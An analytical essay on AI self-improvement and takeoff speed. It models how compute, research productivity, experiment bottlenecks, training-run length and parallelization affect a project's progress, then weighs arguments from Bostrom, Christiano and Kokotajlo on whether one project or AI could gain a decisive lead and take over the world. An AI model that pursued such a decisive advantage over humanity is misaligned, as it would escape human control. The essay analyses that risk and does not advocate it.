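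The worked example also assumes that both projects start with equally good software. A team with something like the efficient algorithm Byrnes describes would start far ahead, and the new algorithm might have easy improvements that nobody had made yet. In that case, an algorithm a hundred times better could fully make up for having a hundredth of the compute. The million-fold figure applies to a team that has to work through the same ideas as everyone else.

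### What a sudden success can buy

The assumption that compute stays fixed is least realistic for a small project that succeeds. If nine people with one room of machines could demonstrate a human-level AI, investors, customers or a government might offer them a hundred times as much compute within weeks.

If the small project in the example got that offer at the beginning, its growth rate would immediately rise sixteenfold without anyone having a new idea, and the time left before its software became infinite would fall from 79 years to 5. Outsiders who had seen the software improve by about 6 per cent each year would now see it double in eight months.

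A rich project cannot make the same jump, because it has already spent the money on chips. A company that owns a tenth of the world's AI chips could increase its supply at most tenfold without waiting for factories to make more, and at the same λ that would raise its growth rate about fourfold. Starting small therefore makes a sudden acceleration more likely, but it doesn't make the small project faster than a large one with equally good software, because the new chips only bring it up to the pace at which the large project started.

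This effect depends on the project having left easily obtained resources unused, which one participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* doubted. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the whole internet. The participant asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have already read most of it while learning to read. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and useful, a project would probably have bought plenty before reaching human level.

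Another participant answered that an AI might be unable to use these resources until it had some missing piece. For example, more text doesn't help a system that cannot read. But the same participant admitted that this only raises the question of why the missing piece would make such a sudden difference.

It seems as doubtful that a language model could improve suddenly by acquiring more text as by acquiring more chips. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, so these systems have little left to gain from suddenly reading all of it. The argument for a sudden scale-up therefore mostly depends on the argument for a sudden discovery.

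Some evidence also suggests that a surge of money speeds up progress less than one might expect. Grace looked at renewable energy, where government funding in developed countries rose steeply in the early 1980s after an oil crisis. She found surprisingly little connection between the funding and several measures of progress, some of which followed almost straight lines throughout. This was a quick look at one field, and AI might respond faster, because a project that buys chips can start more copies of its AI researcher the same day, while new energy researchers take years to train.

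A rich project can still take off quickly after spending its reserves of money. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate reserves that a takeoff can use up. It concludes that if human-level AI comes soon, increasing investment beforehand can greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, partly because developers will be able to run more AI researchers when it begins. Likewise, the large project in the worked example never has a sixteenfold jump in growth, but it starts at the rate the small project reaches only after that jump.

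### What researchers know about *r*

Whether progress would accelerate at all depends on *r*, and estimates of *r* are based on the past work of human researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew in image recognition, language models and *reinforcement learning* (in which a system learns by trial and error). They measured improvement by the fall in the compute needed to train a system to a given standard, and effort by the number of published papers.

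Their central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, they gave a 90 per cent chance that *r* lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so both include values at which progress would fizzle.

A small project's prospects depend heavily on *r*, even within the range of central estimates. A project with a hundredth of a rival's compute would need software about 17,000 times as good to match the rival's initial growth rate if *r* were 1.9, and a trillion times as good if *r* were 1.2.

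Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They put the annual growth in its compute spending at about 3.7-fold and in its staff at about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because they guessed that it took about two-thirds of the research budget. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

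Eth and Davidson's best guess is higher, between 1 and 4. They started from earlier estimates for several kinds of software, ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. They raised their guess because such estimates leave out much of the progress that developers make after the main training run, as well as new abilities that do not show up as greater efficiency. Both adjustments seem reasonable, but Eth and Davidson had to guess their size, and each could double *r*.

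Other errors could make the estimate of *r* too high or too low. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, including a technique from image recognition that most language models now use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so counting more of it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

However, researchers made all this progress while their compute was growing very quickly, and some of the apparent software improvement may really be the result of more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help mainly in very large training runs. If so, *r* would be lower for a project whose compute stopped growing. Compute may also limit progress directly, because researchers need it for experiments. Ho and Whitfill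 roughly correct for this by dividing all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1. However, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting answers from two versions of their model.

Even a good estimate of *r* would not be enough to show how project size affects the speed of self-improvement, because the effect of compute on that speed depends on λ alone, not on the ratio of λ to β. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill regard results like this as unrealistic, and hope that the data can give a better estimate of the ratio than of either number alone.

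With a hundredth of the compute, a project would start 4 times slower if λ were 0.3, 100 times slower if λ were 1, and about 630 times slower if λ were 1.40. So the evidence gives some idea of whether progress would accelerate, but almost none of how much faster a project with more compute would go than one with less.

The equation may also overstate what a very large workforce can do. Jones designed it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that it puts no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many excellent researchers would make infinite progress almost immediately. In reality, some discoveries have to come before others. So past some point, a rich project would gain less from each extra researcher than a fixed λ implies, and its lead over a smaller project would be narrower.

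Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were correct and nothing else slowed research down. They start from recent evidence that better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. With the average values of λ and β, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

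This calculation assumes that progress starts at today's speed. If full automation also brought a sudden increase in research labour, the first doubling might be much shorter, and Eth and Davidson guess it would take one month. At that speed, the same series of doublings would take a little under four months instead of 17. A company would need a huge number of AI researchers on the first day to start that fast.

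### How many researchers a project could run

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a single company could run. AI systems read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

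The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than present systems do, but such an AI might cost far more at first. Eth and Davidson consider an AI that has to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as a human expert does in one second. Ten million copies of it would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect that stage to be short because the cost of running an AI of a given ability has been falling quickly.

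A large project can also run more copies of its AI once training ends. Training takes far more compute than running one copy, and the project can then use the same chips to run many. Eth and Davidson estimate that the machines needed to train a leading system in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. The number rises with the size of the training run. According to a standard rule for language models, a developer with 100 times as much training compute should build a model about ten times as large, which needs about ten times as much compute to run. The developer can therefore run about ten times as many copies, and each copy will be more capable.

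The quality of those copies may matter more than their number. Chan and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. If so, a project that could afford only a small model would be worse off than you would expect from the number of its AI workers.

A hundredth of OpenAI's compute would still be enough to run about 200,000 AI researchers on Chan and colleagues' central estimate. With a millionth of OpenAI's compute, the nine people could run about 20, which would triple the size of their team. With the illustrative λ of 0.6, their research would go about 4,000 times slower than the company's, and the five years in the worked example would become about 20,000 years. To match the company's initial growth rate, they would need software 10¹⁸ times as good, which is beyond the top of Forethought's range. On these assumptions, a team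 that small could not reach superintelligence through self-improvement on the machines it started with, and would need either a far more efficient algorithm or many more chips.

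## Which limits on speed more money and compute can remove

The growth equation includes only researchers and the software they have produced so far. According to it, if an investor gave the nine people as many chips as OpenAI has, they would progress as fast as any company with equally good software. But research also takes experiments, time, some way of dividing up the work and, for now, human help. The new chips would help with some of these much more than with others.

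### Chips for experiments

AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A project with automated researchers therefore needs chips to run them, to carry out their experiments and to train the next system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of chips for any of these uses as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside a shortage of human labour. The growth equation covers only the chips that run the automated researchers.

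How much the other chips matter depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it cannot. A researcher who designs a better experiment that gets the same answer from a tenth of the chips has substituted labour for compute. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easy this is. The inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra compute.

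The table shows the pace of research, relative to its starting pace, in a project that keeps adding AI researchers but has a fixed amount of compute for experiments. It assumes that labour and compute matter equally at the start.

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 330 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 320,000 |
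| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

The lowest elasticity in the table is an estimate for workers and machinery in American factories. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that critics at Epoch AI used this estimate to argue that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would soon end. If the estimate applied to AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as the original staff.

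This ceiling rises in proportion to the number of chips, so a project with a hundredth of the compute has a hundredth of the ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.71, its fastest possible pace is about 6 per cent of the large project's starting pace. A small project can in principle make up for missing chips with much better software if labour and compute are substitutes, but if they are complements, its experiments would also have to need less compute.

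Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. The companies bought so much more compute per employee that the estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

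Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, because experiments may have to grow with leading models to be informative. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly, yet the companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

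Whether the growth equation applies depends on which of these estimates is right. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

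Their data are too weak to settle the matter. They had no direct figures for each company's research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

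Forethought gives some reasons to expect a higher elasticity than in factories. The number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell over the ten years before 2025, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, but software progress did not slow. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. The factory estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Those estimates also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous.

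Factories adapt to a surplus of labour over years, whereas AI researchers who think very quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They would also need to find only one route to better AI that uses little compute. Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is between 0.83 and 1, in which case the shortage of compute would matter mainly in the later stages. This estimate seems slightly optimistic. A thousand times as much labour would make research 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, but only 10 times as fast at 0.83.

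It is unclear how far good judgement can make up for a shortage of experiments. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. Such predictions could let a project skip testing many of the bad ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do it. But small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models, and Chan and colleagues think more data is needed to settle the question.

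Better judgement would not close the gap between projects if all of them had it. Suppose an AI could choose experiments so well that it needed only a hundredth of the usual compute. A project using this AI could match a company with a hundred times as many chips if human experts still chose the company's experiments. If the company used the same AI, the hundredfold difference would remain.

Training a finished design may also cost much less than finding it. Suppose a new model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, about five times as many as GPT-4. At the 2025 price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, the training run would cost about $67 million.

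A modest project might raise that much to follow a recipe it already knew, but might not be able to afford the experiments needed to find one. A company that had paid for those experiments would have good reason to keep the results secret.

If a rich company doubles its compute but also doubles the size of its largest training run, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Extra money allows more of these experiments only if the company's total compute grows faster than its largest training run.

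### The time one turn of the loop takes

The growth equation can reach infinity at a finite date because it treats improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately starts producing more. Real improvements take time to have an effect. Ord compares the process to the howl of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone. Most people don't notice steps that short, but in AI research a step might take months.

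Ord shows that no finite number of steps can produce infinite growth, however large each step is. A project could reach infinity by a certain date only if it completed infinitely many steps before then. Its generation time, the time each step takes, would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite.

He illustrates this with an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Computers double in speed every two years, and then AI takes over the work of improving them. The AI runs on the computers it improves, so each doubling halves the time until the next. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, which adds up to four years, after which the computers would be infinitely fast.

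If the generation time approaches zero too slowly, the project will never complete infinitely many generations in a finite time. Suppose successive generations took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. They would eventually become as short as you like, but their total length would grow without limit. The project would complete 30 generations in four years and 82 in five.

Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one takes three months. The computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, and 512 times as fast after five.

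That is still sixteenfold growth each year, so a minimum generation time prevents infinite growth but allows a fast takeoff. Larger steps could make takeoff even faster. If a system's ability, on some scale, were squared every three months, it would go from 2 to 65,536 in a year.

Three months is a realistic length for a turn that includes training a new model. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take that long or longer, and regard them as probably the most important process that takes a fixed amount of time. Money can shorten a run. A large company can finish a run in three months that would take a small team eighteen, because it can spread the calculations over more chips. But the steps of training have to happen in order, because each one adjusts the model that the previous step produced, so beyond some number, extra chips do little to shorten the run.

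The company could start a new run every week, but a model still couldn't help design its successor until its own run ended. The company could also stop each run early, but the resulting model would be weaker. So the three-month run length is partly a choice about how capable to make each generation.

Better software can shorten training runs. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 per cent. That would save about a day in a three-month run, and it would take 69 such improvements to halve the run's length. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. Eth and Davidson count long training runs and fixed computing power as the two main obstacles to a software-driven explosion, but think workarounds like these might overcome the first.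 Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much such workarounds can help.

Some improvements can be made much faster. An AI can redesign its *scaffold*, the software through which it uses tools and organises its work, in seconds. But Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. He thinks it plausible that progress will accelerate while AI replaces slow human steps, then grow at a fast but steady rate once generation time cannot fall further, and finally slow as the technology approaches its limits.

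The minimum time per generation depends on the training method, so a small team with a different method might have an advantage. Byrnes expects a yet-undiscovered algorithm to finish a training run in a couple of weeks on about ten chips. A team using it could complete about six runs in the time a company with three-month runs completes one.

### Dividing the work

Even if a rich project cannot finish one piece of research much sooner, it might do many pieces at once. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can work on different problems at the same time and combine their results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one useful paper.

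In the growth equation, every doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do this with today's tools, because it would take several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

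He therefore adds another ingredient, *parallelization technology*, which includes the tools and methods that people or AIs use to divide, coordinate and recombine work. A project's effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, its researchers or its ability to use them. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example, since it lets a single research project use more compute at once.

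If parallelization technology improves as quickly as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions about an intelligence explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

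AI systems doing research have some advantages over human researchers, since they can share code and experimental records directly and a new copy can start with everything the others have learned. Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-time gain when AI replaces human researchers. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein working alongside Niels Bohr, who thought differently.

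Little is yet known about how many AI researchers can usefully work together. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some point additional agents would mostly duplicate work, and researchers could measure how far that point moves with better coordination tools.

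A limit of this kind would reduce the benefit of having more resources. Suppose no project could make good use of more than 100,000 AI researchers at once. On Chan and colleagues' central estimate, OpenAI could run 20 million and a project with a hundredth of its compute could run 200,000. Since both would exceed the limit, they would progress at the same pace if they had equally good software and enough compute for experiments. Without the limit, OpenAI would progress 16 times as fast under the growth equation with a λ of 0.6.

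OpenAI could still use its spare chips for larger experiments or for more capable models that cost more to run, so it would probably keep some of its lead. The nine people, with a millionth of OpenAI's compute and only 20 AI researchers, would be far below the limit, so more chips would help them almost as much as the growth equation predicts.

### Tasks that still need people

So far we have assumed that AI researchers can do every part of the job. If AI instead does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people have to do the rest, research can go at most ten times as fast as before, because the remaining tenth still takes people as long as it did. If AI does 99 per cent, the maximum is a hundred times as fast.

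*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem. Better software can make each AI researcher cheaper to run, and it can also reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share shrinks too slowly, growth slows down however cheap the AI labour becomes. In the simple example, suppose new software let a project run a hundred times as many AI researchers but reduced the human share only from 10 to 9 per cent. The maximum speed would rise only from 10 to about 11 times the original.

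A rich project can deal with such tasks by hiring more people. In the simple example, a company with 3,000 human researchers whose AI does 90 per cent of the work could achieve as much as 30,000 people working without AI. Nine people would need an AI that did 99.97 per cent of the work to match it. But if the AI did everything, the number of human staff would no longer matter, and the company's advantage would depend on its chips and software.

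Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the effects of automating research in different parts of the economy. In their model, an advance in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues also found that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this result if automation advances quickly enough.

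Their answer concerns a whole economy. An isolated project would gain little from advances in other fields or from the extra money that a larger economy could spend on research. A company of any size can benefit from both if it sells its AI to other industries.

The human share of the work can fall quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. But writing code is only part of research and development. In August 2026, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If the other 74 per cent took people as long as before, this automation could speed up research by at most 35 per cent.

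That calculation leaves out AI's help with tasks that people still supervise closely, so the true effect could be larger. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The best AI systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. If recent trends continue, they may be able to complete months-long projects by mid-2028. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish.

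It is hard to tell from such measurements how much the remaining tasks will slow progress. We would expect a rapid rise to 26 per cent shortly before full automation, but also if AI were doing the easiest quarter of the work first. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because people with different expectations also make different assumptions about how AI research works.

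### Software, chip design and chip factories

A project that runs short of compute could also use its AI to get better chips. Whether it can do this alone depends on which of three feedback loops it uses.

In the *software loop*, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, and the resulting system runs on chips the project already has. The loop can be very fast because the team doesn't have to build anything and some improvements take effect almost immediately, but a shortage of chips for experiments may eventually slow it down.

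In the *chip-design loop*, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. AI already helps engineers design chips. A project does not need its own factory, but it needs enough money to place an order, a manufacturer willing to accept it and a data centre where it can use the chips. However quickly its AI finished a design, the AI would still run on the old chips for months while the new ones were being made.

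In the *chip-production loop*, AI improves chip factories and the machines inside them, and might eventually run both with robots. This could produce more and better chips, and so remove a shortage that better software cannot. But it requires factories, specialised suppliers and power stations. Ord says the slowest loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that now use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on chips. Automated research could shorten that, though engineers or robots would still have to build and test the new machines.

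A project in one room can run only the software loop on its own. A large company can also pay manufacturers to take part in the chip-design loop while its AI keeps improving the software, and a government might be able to organise all three loops. The small project's AI might later earn enough to hire the same manufacturers, but by then it would be part of a much larger operation.

Tasks that still need people and shortages of experimental compute slow a small project more than its richer rivals, which can hire staff and buy chips. Projects that use the same methods all face the same minimum generation time, however much money they have. Only projects with enough AI researchers reach the limits on parallel work, so those limits slow the rich project more and narrow its lead.

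## Whether one project can gain and keep a decisive lead

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival when takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts a week, the company's AI will be far beyond human ability before the rival's takeoff has started. If it lasts five years, the rival will reach each stage three months later, and may never be far enough behind for the company's AI to dominate the rival. Premise 3, that the improvement happens mostly inside one project, is therefore much easier to defend if takeoff is very fast. Defending it for a slower takeoff requires explaining how one project gets far ahead and why the others can't catch up.

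### Bostrom's frontrunner and Christiano's rivals

According to Grace's summary, the leading projects in the historical cases Bostrom looked at were between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. He expected a faster takeoff to widen the gap, but several of the other factors he listed could help a frontrunner even in a slow one. Ideas may spread slowly between projects. Governments may not regulate or confiscate the winner's gains. A project that gets far enough ahead may find it easy to stay there. AI might also solve problems of loyalty, because a project could grow by running more copies of its AI instead of hiring people who could sell its secrets or leave to found a competitor.

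Bostrom added that a second project might begin its own takeoff before the first had finished and still be far inferior when the first reached superintelligence. The large project in the earlier worked example, whose software would become infinitely good after five years, shows how this could happen. If an identical rival starts three months later, the leader's software is 29 per cent better than the rival's at that point. By the time the leader's software has improved a million-fold, it is about 18 times as good as the rival's, although the rival is still three months behind.

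That example assumes each project does all its own research. Grace pointed out that before crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If so, a project will struggle to build a large lead before its AI does most of the work.

Christiano expected rivals to stay close behind. In his guest contribution to Grace's page, he argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. In a war, selling a technology may strengthen an enemy, but groups still have reason to share it with allies, and he expected them to do so until at most a handful of factions remained.

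A reader objected that a project might dominate the world without controlling half its economy. Christiano replied that even the 10,000-fold gain in productivity he had mentioned would give a billion-dollar team only about $10 trillion a year, a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. By this reasoning, a leader needs either an extraordinary gain in productivity or a very large starting share of the world's resources. A company that started with $40 billion a year would need only a 250-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

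He allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, partly because other people would have to fail to anticipate the change. He also thought that a firm that became economically dominant was more likely to have its assets seized than to succeed in seizing anyone else's.

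### A thirty-year lead in a few months

Christiano had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted this and tried to show that one project could still gain a decisive lead. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world.

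Kokotajlo's argument started with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after navies introduced iron-hulled steamships, and later ships made those obsolete in turn. He guessed that if the Germany of 1939 had gone back to 1910, it would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the rest of the world. He concluded that a great power with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered everyone else at several points in the past 300 years. None did, because a few great powers were always at roughly the same level.

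Thirty years' worth of progress would take three years if progress were ten times faster, and 0.3 years, or a little under four months, if it were a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo inferred that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive at those speeds, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo then explained how a project could keep such a lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. He imagined projects that can each publish a discovery or keep it private. Each project can use all the public discoveries but only its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries can therefore use the most discoveries overall, even if it makes only a small part of the world's total. If having more discoveries also helps it make new ones, its lead will grow.

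Private discoveries might still get out through spies, leaks or sales. Kokotajlo did not expect spying and leaking to become 10 or 100 times faster, because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. He also did not expect companies to come under much more pressure to sell their discoveries. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company was willing to cover the losses. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but he thought a whole economy was much harder to keep secret than an AI project.

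In the scenario Kokotajlo found plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early in takeoff, and the frontrunner is a year ahead. Spies and leaks cut its lead to six months by midway through. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But at the speeds he had assumed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and it would equal 30 years only if progress was at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The 30-year figure also comes from countries that already had armies and factories, so it may be too low for a company that has neither.

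### Ideas, time and the share of progress made in-house

A few months later he found a more serious problem, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lead measured in time.

Suppose a project has 100 private ideas and its rivals find 100 ideas a year. The rivals then need a year to catch up. If they start to find 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 private ideas give the project a lead of only a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

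The lead the project needs has also become a tenth as long, so the project is no closer to dominating anyone. A 30-year lead at the old pace and a three-year lead at the new pace both equal 3,000 ideas, and the project still has 100. Kokotajlo's original argument compared the new, shorter requirement with the old, longer lead.

He illustrated the correction with two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, a one-year lead stays a one-year lead, but once progress is 30 times faster, that year covers as much progress as 30 years did before.

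Suppose the leading project finds 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. Kokotajlo compared this to two cars pushed equally by a strong wind, which provides 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration. The front car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

The table continues the example of the project with 100 private ideas. It assumes that public research produces 1,000 ideas a year, that nothing leaks and that rivals have only public ideas.

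| Share of the project's new ideas found in-house | Private ideas after three years | Lead after three years | Time to reach 3,000 private ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 7 weeks | 287 years |
| 10 per cent | 433 | 5 months | 26 years |
| 30 per cent | 1,386 | 1.4 years | 7 years |
| 50 per cent | 3,100 | 3.1 years | 3 years |

If research were another ten times faster, every time in the last column would be a tenth as long. A project that found 30 per cent of its ideas in-house would then need about eight months, while one that found 1 per cent would still need 29 years.

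In his review, Kokotajlo guessed that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 per cent of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Based on the table, this looks reasonable if progress is close to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, and doubtful if it is only 10 times faster. The table also confirms his original point that a leader does not have to outdo the rest of the world combined. But it leaves out leaks and rediscoveries, so real leads would grow more slowly.

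A commenter on the review argued that technology might speed up much more than the social processes through which secrets leak, which would make it easier to keep many ideas private. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of its lead. He also learned that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could.

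A project protects its lead by producing a large share of the relevant progress itself, which usually takes a lot of staff and compute. Suppose nine people add one private improvement to published methods and models that anyone can download. Nearly all their progress comes from public research. They may have the best system in the world for a few months, but as public research accelerates, others will catch up sooner.

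A small project can have a large share if it discovers something that makes most public research irrelevant, as Byrnes expects. Its lead then lasts only while the discovery stays secret. With λ at 0.6, a company that learned the secret and had 100 times as much compute would progress 16 times as fast, and could repeat three months of the small project's work in about six days.

### How far apart developers are

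The easiest lead to measure is that of the best *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, over *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

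Followers are further behind in some fields than in others. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so Raschka's figure of three months may be too low.

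The leading closed developers are closer to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind. Anthropic took the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2. Judging by released models, no company is close to a decisive lead.

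However, the same number of months now represents a larger difference in ability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so a four-month gap today represents about as much difference in ability as a gap of nearly eight months did before. If Kokotajlo's correction described the industry exactly, and the leaders had a fixed number of private ideas, the gap in months should have roughly halved. The lags at release that Raschka lists since mid-2024 range from 64 to 175 days and show no clear trend, but they are too little evidence to tell whether the gap has halved.

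These figures all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that how long a follower will need to reach the leader's present position is a separate question, and much harder to answer. That time depends partly on compute. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it did not have enough compute to serve them.

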